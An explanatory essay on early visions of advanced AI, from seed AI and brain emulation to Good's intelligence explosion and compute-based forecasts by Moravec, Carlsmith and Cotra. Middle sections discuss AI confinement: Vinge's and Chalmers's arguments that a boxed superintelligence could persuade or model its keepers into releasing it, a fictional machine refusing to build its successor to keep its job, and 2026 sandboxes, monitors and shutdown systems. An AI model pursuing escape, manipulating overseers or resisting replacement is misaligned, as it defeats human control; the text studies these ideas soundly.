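# The "brain in a box" and the copied human brain: early pictures of advanced AI

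## Two early pictures of advanced AI

Two pictures of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) dominated discussion of its long-term future until the early 2010s. In the first, the "brain in a box", a mind of roughly human ability appears quite suddenly in a single machine. In the second, whole brain emulation, researchers scan a particular person's brain in enough detail to run a working model of it as software. Writers call the running copy an emulation, an "em" or an "upload".

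The two kinds of AI have little in common except that both run on computers. The brain in a box is designed, and may work nothing like a human mind. An emulation is a copy of a particular person's brain, and if the copying works, it has that person's memories, skills and attachments. So people who agreed that machines would one day outthink humans could still expect very different things of those machines, depending on which kind they pictured.

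### A program in one machine

In the "brain in a box" picture, a small team spends years on a program that can inspect and rewrite its own code. For most of that time it is a poor programmer, and nearly all the progress comes from the people. Then one version can improve the part of itself that makes the improvements, and the new version finds changes that the old one missed. Within a week, the team goes from teaching the program to being unable to follow what it is doing.

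The economist Robin Hanson summarized this scene in December 2008, near the end of a long blog debate with its best-known proponent, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Hanson's summary, which appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a single AI grows within roughly a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He guessed that this would take some sixty doublings of its capability, or about one every three hours.

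Yudkowsky did not accept the figure. He expected that the AI would need some years of work to reach a critical point, and would then have to grow a hundredfold to a millionfold before it could develop nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom). He added that his argument would work equally well if the takeoff lasted two years instead of a week, so the week is probably best read as an illustration. The small scale of the project is a more stable part of the picture. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) recalls a typical scenario in which a small team with very little computing power builds an AI that becomes superhuman within days, weeks or perhaps months. His subtitle, "Brain in a box in a basement", uses a phrase from a 2011 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

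In the "brain in a box" picture, the program need not think as its makers do. Yudkowsky (2002) wrote in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, "Humans are not good examples of minds-in-general". Evolution adapted human thought and emotion to hunter-gatherer life and to nerve cells that fire at most about 200 times a second, but a programmer works under neither constraint.

### A person running as software

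A contract lawyer lets technicians take her brain apart. They record each small unit (a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells), its internal state and its connections to the others. A computer then runs the resulting model. She wakes up with her memories intact and sees through a camera. After some practice with her new hands, she goes back to drafting contracts.

Hanson (1994) described a procedure close to this one in *If Uploads Come First*, fourteen years before the debate with Yudkowsky. The technicians need a "good enough" model of how each unit changes as it interacts with its neighbours, but they do not need to know how the units together produce a lawyer's mind. Hanson compared the job to porting software to a new kind of computer, which an engineer can do without understanding the program, as long as she understands the language of its code. He expected early attempts to go badly.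 If the model left out, say, the hormonal regulation of emotion, the upload might go mad or attempt suicide. On whether an upload would feel anything, he observed only that it would have to act as if it did, and that many people would therefore believe it.

The lawyer is Hanson's own example, though in his essay she is already an upload when the story starts. Someone offers to pay for a second copy of her. The two minds are identical at the moment of copying, then diverge. The original keeps the spouse, the job and the paintings, while the copy keeps her full training in contract law but otherwise has to start from nothing.

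Hanson and Yudkowsky both recommended freezing people when doctors can no longer save them. Hanson's reason was that someone might later be able to emulate a frozen brain.

### The basic terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that a person can do. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) for systems that could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation, whether or not they were modelled on the brain. Hardly anyone noticed, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that his colleague Shane Legg came up with it independently as a book title. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's article only some years later. There is still no agreed test for AGI. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence,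 Where’s the Finish Line?* cites the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction of a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics.

A *superintelligence* is a system that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. One might arise through an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which machines design smarter machines, which then design even smarter ones.

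A *seed AI* is a designed program, modest at first, that improves by rewriting its own code. The term is Yudkowsky's. In his 2002 paper, he described human culture as weak self-improvement, because each discovery makes the next one easier but the brain that makes the discoveries stays the same. A seed AI would instead improve the thing that does the improving. He called this strong self-improvement and knew of no precedent for it in nature. He did not expect it to make getting started easy, because the program could contribute little until it became more intelligent, and the programmers would have to do the work. In a 2006 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky cautioned that many of his opinions had changed since he wrote the paper, but the seed AI was still central to his case in 2008.

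A *local takeoff*, or "foom", is an intelligence explosion in which one project quickly outgrows the rest of the world. In a global takeoff, growth speeds up for nearly everyone because ideas and products spread. Hanson thought a global takeoff was more likely, based on history. The earliest form of life seems to have wiped out all its rivals, but farming and industry gave their pioneers a much smaller advantage. He thought this was mainly because information had become harder to contain.

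### What AI could do when the pictures formed

In 1990, the AI that businesses paid for was mostly expert systems. Engineers interviewed a specialist and wrote down what the specialist knew as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, and the program could do nothing that the rules did not cover. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had started a project called Cyc in 1984 to get around this limit by entering common sense by hand, one statement at a time. Neural networks, which learn from examples, also existed, but they were tiny. One at Bell Labs that read handwritten postcodes had about ten thousand adjustable numbers.

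By 2000 the most famous AI program was IBM's Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper surveys the methods then in use: search trees, neural networks, genetic algorithms, and networks of linked concepts. In his view, a programmer could set up any of these from scratch without first building anything like a memory or a sense of sight, which made them handy tools but poor candidates for a mind. He blamed "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence. He granted that a neural network could learn any problem that was easy enough for the available computing power, and the growth in computing power since then has brought more problems within reach.

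By 2010, programs that learned from data were in everyday use, filtering spam, ranking search results and translating web pages well enough to give the gist. But each did one job, and none could discuss whatever topic a user raised or write useful software from a request in plain English. A neural network would not win the leading image-recognition contest until 2012.

People trying to predict how a machine of human ability would behave had no weaker version to study, and the brain was the only working example of general intelligence. Hanson's 1994 scenario starts from the brain's complexity. If nobody can work out how to program a mind, computers may match the brain's raw power well before anyone writes software to match, and copying a brain becomes the quicker way to reach human-level AI.

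Evolution produced a reasoning creature specified by about 750 megabytes of DNA, so Yudkowsky saw no good reason to think that human designers could never do the same. He also noted that prefrontal brain capacity, relative to other primates, grew roughly sixfold in the five million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows sixfold in 3.9 years. This comparison concerns hardware, however, and Yudkowsky himself thought that intelligence depended more on software.

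Some of the imagery also came from fiction. When Yudkowsky asked what Hanson would do with unlimited power, Hanson imagined Tolkien's ring on a pedestal with a dozen people around it. He wrote that he would grab it if he thought he would use it better than whoever was about to take it. He added that this was a very dramatic story, and that people tend to overestimate how likely such stories are.

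### How developers make a language model

The leading AI systems of 2026 were developed in neither of these ways. They are built around a large language model, a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and act. The network passes data through layers of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, and the strength of each connection between units is called its weight. Training sets the weights automatically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that an algorithm adjusts them when the model makes mistakes, and that the model learns which patterns in the data are useful.

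Developers begin with random weights and a very large body of text. The network reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If it gave that token a 50% chance, the penalty is 0.69, and if it gave 1%, the penalty is 4.6. The algorithm calculates how each weight contributed to the penalty and adjusts them all slightly in the direction that would have lowered it. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, then facts, and then a good deal about how arguments, programs and people behave, because all of this helps it predict the next token.

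At this stage the network continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks. So the developers train it further, which they call post-training. They show it examples of good answers. People, or other models, compare several of its answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The developers also set it tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing code that has to pass a test, and reinforce successful attempts.

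Until about 2025, most progress in AI came from larger models, more data and more computing power in the initial training. Since then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a growing share has come from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, which lets a model work through intermediate steps before it answers. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

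The finished model is a file of numbers called weights. A company loads it onto specialised chips in data centres and can run thousands of instances at once from the same weights, each a separate copy with its own conversation or task. An instance may search the web, run programs or hand part of a job to other instances. What it learns while working does not ordinarily change the weights, though developers can use records of its work to train a later model.

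### Five questions for every case

A seed AI, an emulated lawyer and a language model are different enough that a general argument about "advanced AI" can easily be true of one and false of another. Five questions help to keep them apart:

- Is it one mind or many?
- Did its makers design it, copy it or train it?
- Where do its values come from?
- How large is the project?
- How sudden is the change?

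In 2002, Yudkowsky suspected that a project might never choose to divide its hardware among several AIs. He argued that people work in groups because nobody can build a bigger person, and that one human has a great advantage over six chimpanzees. In Hanson's picture, there are many uploads almost from the start, and he wondered which copies of a friend should get a Christmas card.

An AI system's values depend a good deal on how it was made. An emulation inherits the values of the person it was copied from, although Hanson expected competition among copies to favour those most willing to keep copying themselves. A designed mind has whatever values its programmers managed to give it. Yudkowsky thought this would go badly by default, with researchers who had only shallow insight building a system whose values would drift as it rewrote itself and then become permanently fixed. Developers of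 a language model choose its training text, feedback and tasks, which together produce values that nobody specified directly.

Hanson cited Douglas Engelbart's group as historical evidence against the small team. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. His group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak because better tools did not give the team better brains. Both explanations fit the episode about equally well, so it does not settle much about a program that could improve its own intelligence.

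Both pictures involve a sudden change. Hanson expected a sharp transition to begin on the day investors find that they can make money by creating uploads, but the break he described is in the labour market, not in the ability of any one machine. The brain-in-a-box scenario contains two jumps, as the researcher Ben Garfinkel pointed out in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020). The first leads, within a day or perhaps a month, from a world of narrow and fairly inconsequential programs to a single system about as capable as a person. The second leads from that system to a superintelligence. Garfinkel thought that writers had argued at length for the second jump but had mostly taken the first for granted.

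## Good's ultraintelligent machine and the idea of a sealed computer

In the late 1940s, newspapers called the first electronic computers "electronic brains", although each one filled a room and did little more than arithmetic. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a machine might come to think if programmers imitated a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educated it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so the starting program might be fairly easy to write. He expected the education to take about as much work as a human child's.

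kube-dojo's *The Imitation Game*, a history of Turing's work in this period, traces the idea to a 1948 report in which he discussed educating machines by reward and punishment. In the 1950 paper, he used Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to argue that a pupil does not need the usual senses as long as pupil and teacher can communicate in both directions.

In a 1951 warning that Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing also imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even if they succeeded, he expected humans to feel greatly humbled as a species.

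### Good's argument for an explosion

The statistician I. J. Good had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war. In a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he said that once a machine was good enough, people could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow that might lead to a utopia or to human extermination. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

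Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

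This condition is strange because it leaves people depending on the machine to tell them how to control it. Good did not suggest locking the machine up. He did consider that it might refuse to help, as in a science fiction story where a machine would not design its successor for fear of losing its job. He thought such a machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Yudkowsky's seed AI also improves itself, but mainly by changing its own code.

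Good's argument begins with a machine that is, by definition, already far ahead of everyone. He relied on a guess about cost to explain how such a machine could come about. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that building one would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable", without giving a calculation, that anyone who could build a machine as intelligent as a man could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price.

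It is also unclear whether the improvements would continue. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's argument in three steps: people will build AI of human level, someone will soon extend it beyond that level, and further rounds of design will soon produce a system as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. The last step depends on what he called a proportionality thesis, which states that any increase in a designer's intelligence leads to at least a comparable increase in the intelligence of the best system it can design.

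The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the gains might shrink. If the first redesign adds ten points of intelligence, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on, the total gain never reaches twenty. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers pointed out that his definitions already required every step to be at least some fixed size. That answers the formal objection but leaves open whether steps of that size would remain possible. Chalmers admitted that he had no conclusive argument that they would, though he thought it would be very surprising if evolution had come close to the limits of intelligence.

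Chalmers also repeated a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. Suppose we train a "superteacher" who is better than any existing teacher at every part of the job. Training teachers is part of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would expect this to happen, probably because there is a limit to what a pupil's brain can take in. Chalmers allowed that designing AI might differ from teaching in this respect. Still, the parody shows that an activity can be applied to itself without growing explosively.

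Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. An earlier writer had estimated the economist J. M. Keynes's value to the world at £100 billion or more. Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, although he noted that "the sign is uncertain". He doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of Keynes's estimated value to build it.

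### A network that learns like a child

Most of Good's paper is about the brain. He believed the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a vast artificial neural network, and that it would be taught much like a child. With suitable settings and good connections to its senses and limbs, it could learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement. He thought the machine would be easier to teach if it was something of a robot.

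Good based his case for a network partly on arithmetic. He estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, all able to work at once. Computers might eventually send pulses a million times faster than neurons, but they did far fewer things at the same time. So he expected the machine would need to be "ultraparallel", with at least millions of units operating together. He was not certain of this, because a machine with reliable parts might manage with fewer operations than a brain, whose neurons sometimes fail.

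To connect so many units, he suggested giving them tiny radios. Two units would be connected if they used nearly the same frequency, and more accurate tuning would make the connection stronger. Reinforcement would improve the tuning.

Good also proposed a learning rule. Each artificial synapse would have one of a fixed set of strengths. Its strength would have a small chance of dropping by one step if the synapse went unused for some time, and of rising by one step if it helped to activate or inhibit an artificial neuron. He wanted the chances to be small because otherwise the strengths would change too quickly for the machine to be useful. Language models use a different learning rule, but what they learn is also stored in the strengths of their connections.

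Good explained how such a network could hold ideas using a theory from the psychologist Donald Hebb. Hebb had proposed that the brain represents an idea by a "cell assembly", a group of neurons that fire together. Good added smaller groups called subassemblies, which different assemblies can share and may stay active after an assembly stops firing. He suggested that the meaning of a statement consists of the subassemblies it leaves active, because these affect what the listener thinks next.

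Good represented the meaning of a statement as a set of values, one for each assembly that might fire next. Each value is the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, the probability that the assembly fires if the listener has been told the statement and the probability that it fires if the listener has been told the statement is false. If hearing "there is a dog in the garden" makes someone ten times as likely to think of the gate as hearing that there is no dog, the value for the gate is the natural logarithm of ten, or about 2.3. The negation of the statement has the same values with opposite signs. Good offered the formula only as a first approximation. He did not think that designers would have to solve every problem of meaning, because the network might learn meanings as a child does.

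Language was central to Good's plan. The machine would need a strong command of ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. Good even thought natural language, more than formal logic, might be an essential ingredient of scientific imagination.

Chalmers notes that few people appreciated the article at the time, and that later discussion took place mostly outside universities. Many writers who took up Good's ideas, such as Yudkowsky with his seed AI, kept the single machine and the explosion but wrote much less about schooling. Chalmers quotes Good's definition and the sentence about the last invention, but stops just before the condition about docility.

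Chalmers still considered AI that people create through learning or artificial evolution, and observed that its makers would have only indirect control over its values. They could choose the starting state and the learning algorithm, and reward some actions and not others. But the best-known scenarios came to involve a human-written program on a computer that someone had to guard.

### From a power switch to a locked room

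Good imagined his machine with a large electronic computer "at its beck and call", along with a multimillion-dollar system for looking up information. The idea of confining such a machine came later. K. Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) helped to popularize nanotechnology, also expected superhuman AI and regarded it as a threat. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that Drexler argued people could confine such machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge described this as Good's machine "with a dose of caution".

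Vinge thought confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoners. At that ratio, a year for a prisoner is about 32 seconds for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of prisoner time, a prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

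Whoever owns the computer in this example can presumably run it more slowly. Vinge's point about advice is harder to answer, because the masters want the prisoner's help and cannot benefit from it without doing some of what the prisoner suggests.

### Chalmers's leakproof world

Chalmers proposed confining an AI at first to a simulated world inside a computer, where it could do as it liked while researchers watched. He reasoned that even programmers who had tried to make an AI benign would want to check before giving it free access to the world. Checking it in a robot body would be risky, because a robot can hurt people and may compete with them for space and energy. In the ideal case, which he called the "leakproof singularity", nothing can leak out of the simulation. The AIs inside might design better AIs for many generations before anyone decided whether to let them out.

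He then argued that nobody could achieve this ideal, or would want to. A perfectly sealed AI might be safe, but an AI is useful or interesting to people only if it has some effect on them. At a minimum they have to observe it, and as soon as they do, information has passed from the simulated world into theirs.

Information that leaves a sealed computer can influence the people who decide whether to release the system. They would have reasons to release it, since much of the benefit of a very intelligent system would come from letting it act in the world. Chalmers thought that a superintelligence in communication with them could find a way to persuade them. Even without direct communication, a system that had human texts to study could model its observers' psychology and behave in whatever way would lead them to let it out.

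The walls would therefore also have to keep out information about people. But people design the simulated world, so an intelligent inhabitant might learn something about them from the world's quirks. Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to escape a virtual world almost certainly would.

The point about observation is nearly true by definition, but the claim about persuasion is a prediction that had little evidence behind it. In a footnote, Chalmers cited Yudkowsky's AI-box role-plays of 2002, which assumed one mind, one keeper and one text channel between them.

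He still recommended simulated worlds for early AI, around or somewhat above human level. Researchers could probably observe such systems for a while without losing control, and this would almost certainly be safer than building robots. The approach would have considerable drawbacks, because a simulated mind can run no faster than the host computer allows, and simulating the physics of a whole world would take enormous computing power.

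A design that needs less computation would give the world simple physics and run the inhabitants' minds as separate programs. Chalmers noted that the inhabitants would find no brains in their heads and would probably conclude that mind and matter are separate substances. They would also have more difficulty altering their own minds, which would tend to slow an intelligence explosion.

If the researchers disliked what they saw, they could leave the AIs in isolation. Switching them off might be unacceptable, because destroying a population of conscious beings would be a form of genocide, but the researchers could slow the simulation's clock while they worked on something else. If they liked what they saw, they could remove the barriers in stages, first allowing limited communication and later giving the AIs bodies in the real world and access to their own code. This plan was for designed AI,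 but Chalmers would have preferred human-based AI to come first if possible, since an emulation would probably share the basic values of the person it came from.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy connected the leakproof world with Butler Lampson's 1973 "confinement problem" of how to stop a computer program from leaking the data entrusted to it. Yampolskiy held that people should never release a confined AI, even one they had reason to think benign. Chalmers doubted this because he expected somebody to build an unconfined AI sooner or later, and he thought it would be better if the first unconfined AI was benign.

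### Whether a mind can grow in a box

Vinge and Chalmers worried that a sealed mind would get out. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2012), in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, doubted that it could become superintelligent. His title refers to a philosophers' thought experiment about a brain kept alive in a tank. He defended a "situated and embodied" view of cognition, in which intelligence depends on a constant, rich exchange between an agent's senses, its movements and the outside world, which a closed system lacks. Heylighen expected superhuman intelligence to emerge only as a "Global Brain", a self-organizing network of people, computers and other technologies.

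Chalmers replied that if intelligence needs a body and a culture, designers can supply them. They can put the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings along with its brain. This would take more computing power, and in answering a related objection he allowed an extra century for it. He did not think this changed the argument, which concerned what would happen within centuries. Heylighen had also suggested that a lack of values might hold back an intelligence explosion, because values need a rich environment. Chalmers answered that an AI in a rich environment would not have this problem.

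This seems a good reply to the claim that no AI could ever become superintelligent, but it raises a problem for the leakproof world. Chalmers had advised designers to minimize what an AI could learn about them, and a simulated culture rich enough to educate a mind might well reveal a good deal about the people who made it. A culture that the AIs developed themselves would reveal less, though nobody knows how long that would take.

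Language models have since acquired a great deal of ability from text without having a body, which fits Turing's remark about Helen Keller better than a strict reading of Heylighen. But people with bodies wrote that text, and the models later learned from human feedback and from tasks they carried out with tools. Heylighen was right at least that these systems did not develop in isolation.

### Containment in 2026

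OpenAI now trains its most capable models with no live internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes that restrict what a model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of the company's strongest models continually test these defences by trying to reach the internet, break through security boundaries or contact agents that should be out of reach.

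OpenAI strengthened its defences after a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and that the new security requirements caused significant costs and delays. Automated monitors also examine how the models use their tools, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

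*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a counterpart to Turing's power switch, a system called Control Room. Whenever a research job requests output from a model, Control Room checks whether the job has permission to continue. If a monitor withdraws permission, the output stops within 35 seconds, and if Control Room fails, no job gets any output. To Vinge's prisoner, who thinks a million times faster than its captors, 35 seconds would feel like about 13 months. The models of 2026 are nowhere near a million times faster than people, and many of their monitors are also computer programs.

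OpenAI's release process resembles the gradual removal of barriers that Chalmers described. The company first keeps a model in sandboxes for research, then lets employees use it for practical work, and finally releases it to the public, with a safety review before each move. As the model gains access to more of the world, the company relies less on isolation and more on the model's alignment (whether it behaves as intended) and on controls in the surrounding system.

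But sandboxes now hold training runs and large numbers of agents instead of one mind. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone tests it in a sandbox, so its developers no longer try to keep information about people from it. They also build it for use outside the sandbox. For example, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs on its users' own computers.

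## Moravec's estimate: measuring AI against the brain

In the early 1970s, most AI researchers thought computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence and only the ideas were missing. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, joked that human-level intelligence would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. His student Hans Moravec was writing programs that judged distances from pairs of camera images, but the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to do even that in real time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls concluding that a machine would need enormously more speed and memory to do the work of a whole nervous system.

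No one knew how much more computing power AI would need. The Foresight Institute's *HEPP* recounts a prediction by the engineer Vannevar Bush that an "electronic brain" would be the size of the Empire State Building and need Niagara Falls to cool it. In 1974, Moravec estimated the number of switching operations in the brain, compared them with switching in computer circuits, and arrived at about 10¹² (a trillion) operations per second. Computers in AI laboratories performed about a million. In a 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he argued that engineers could close this millionfold gap in ten years.

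In 1965, Good used the number of neurons in the brain to argue for a machine with millions of parts working in parallel. Moravec used the brain's computing power to estimate when computers would match it.

### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec made the calculation more carefully in his book *Mind Children* (1988) and revised it ten years later. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs already did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the steps:

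- The retina sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports whether there is an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image.
- It does this for about ten images a second.
- A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.

Multiplying these gives a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per unit of volume, matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

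The 1988 total was ten times lower. Moravec's *The Universal Robot*, which cites the book, gives the same billion operations for the retina but ten trillion (10¹³) for the brain, so he had multiplied by 10,000. He later explained that he first scaled by the number of neurons, then switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

Neither multiplier closely matches his own figures. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000. It also describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. The brain has 30,000 times the volume of a retina a full centimetre square, so the ratio of 100,000 assumes a retina with about a third of that area. These discrepancies are large for an estimate of the brain but matter less for a forecast. If computers double in power every year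 or two, a tenfold error moves the date by only three to seven years.

Moravec offered two checks on his estimate, the first from chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each. That made Deep Blue equivalent to a 3-million-MIPS machine when playing chess, or a thirtieth of his figure for a person. Moravec thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the champion Deep Blue beat, could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that fraction and a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

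The second check was memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS. Computers that people find comfortable to use have had about the same ratio throughout their history.

Moravec's total works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He said that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, so a detailed emulation of a brain would need much more computing power. He was estimating the computing power needed for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons.

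### Reading off a date

In 1998, the largest supercomputers could already do a few million MIPS. Moravec doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

The date then depends on how quickly computing gets cheaper. Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, mentions a new Apple laptop that cost $1,600 and could do more than 500 MIPS. His target was 200,000 times higher, or between 17 and 18 doublings. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. Starting from 1999, computers would reach the target in about 2034, 2025 or 2017 at those respective rates. Moravec predicted that home computers would have that much power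 before 2030.

His earlier predictions gave much sooner dates, mostly because he had assumed a larger budget. In 1974, he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo Moon programme could build the machine in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s, he was hoping for an effort like that of the weapons laboratories, which would take about twenty years. In *Mind Children*, he predicted a $10,000 machine in about 2020 or 2030. Between 1974 and 1998, his estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, which delays the date by one decade at the price trend he had first plotted. Reducing the budget from billions of dollars to $1,000 delays it by about three decades.

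When colleagues pointed out that AI had made little progress in fifty years, Moravec answered that weak hardware had held the field back. From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout because researchers moved to cheaper machines as their funding shrank. After 1990, the power available to them doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognize speech and steer vehicles across the country. This fits his view, although better learning methods arrived in the same years.

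Moravec expected computers to match human abilities gradually, not as soon as the hardware became affordable. He compared computers to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands and chess and theorem proving in the foothills. He expected the water to cover the peaks, which he labelled "locomotion", "hand-eye coordination" and "social interaction", within about half a century.

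### From running a mind to training one

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the method to a much larger audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and forecast that a machine would pass Turing's test of conversation by 2029. He put the "Singularity", when machine intelligence would transform human life beyond recognition, in 2045. Because computing gets cheaper exponentially, his higher estimate delayed the predicted dates by only a few years.

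The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He reviewed the evidence, consulted more than thirty experts and compared several methods. He gave most weight to adding up the computation needed to model what the brain's parts do. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and twice a second. If modeling each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

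Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. He put less weight on scaling up from the retina, partly because the retina may differ too much from the rest of the brain. Still, Moravec's 10¹⁴ is within his preferred range.

Carlsmith also stressed that these figures assume somebody already has the right software. A neural network gets its software through training, which takes far more computation than running the finished network once. One image classifier he mentions uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture, but its training took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much.

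### Cotra's biological anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI with the methods of 2020 (Cotra 2020, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*). A transformative AI is, roughly, one that could raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Since nobody had trained one, she looked for processes in nature that had produced intelligence and used each as an "anchor".

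The simplest anchor is a human lifetime. Suppose the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a baby into a fully productive adult. Then

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Cotra doubted that engineers would match this. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading, and babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language. She therefore raised the figure a thousandfold, to 10²⁷, though she called the size of the adjustment somewhat arbitrary.

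Evolution is at the other extreme. Animals have had neurons for about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time and that the average one had a nervous system like a tiny worm's, which performs about 10⁴ FLOP per second. Multiplying these numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP for all of evolution.

Three more anchors are based on a neural network of roughly brain size. Cotra assumed it would run on about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times her figure for the brain, and would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ adjustable numbers, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Larger networks need more training examples, and she used existing systems to estimate how many more. The computation needed for training is then the number of examples, times the length of each in seconds, times the FLOP per second.

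Cotra was most uncertain about the length of a training example, which she called the "horizon". A network learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one learning to run a research project might have to work for months before it gets a useful signal. Her estimates run from about 10³¹ FLOP for the shortest horizon to about 10³⁸ for the longest.

The last anchor, the genome, keeps the long horizon but gives the network only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, the same 750 million that Yudkowsky had found encouraging. With one example per number and an average horizon of five years, the compute required comes to about 10³³ FLOP.

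| Anchor | What it assumes | Training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training is about as efficient as a person growing up | 10²⁴, adjusted to 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Examples last seconds or minutes | About 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The network is as compact as human DNA | About 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples last hours or days | Between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ | 30% |
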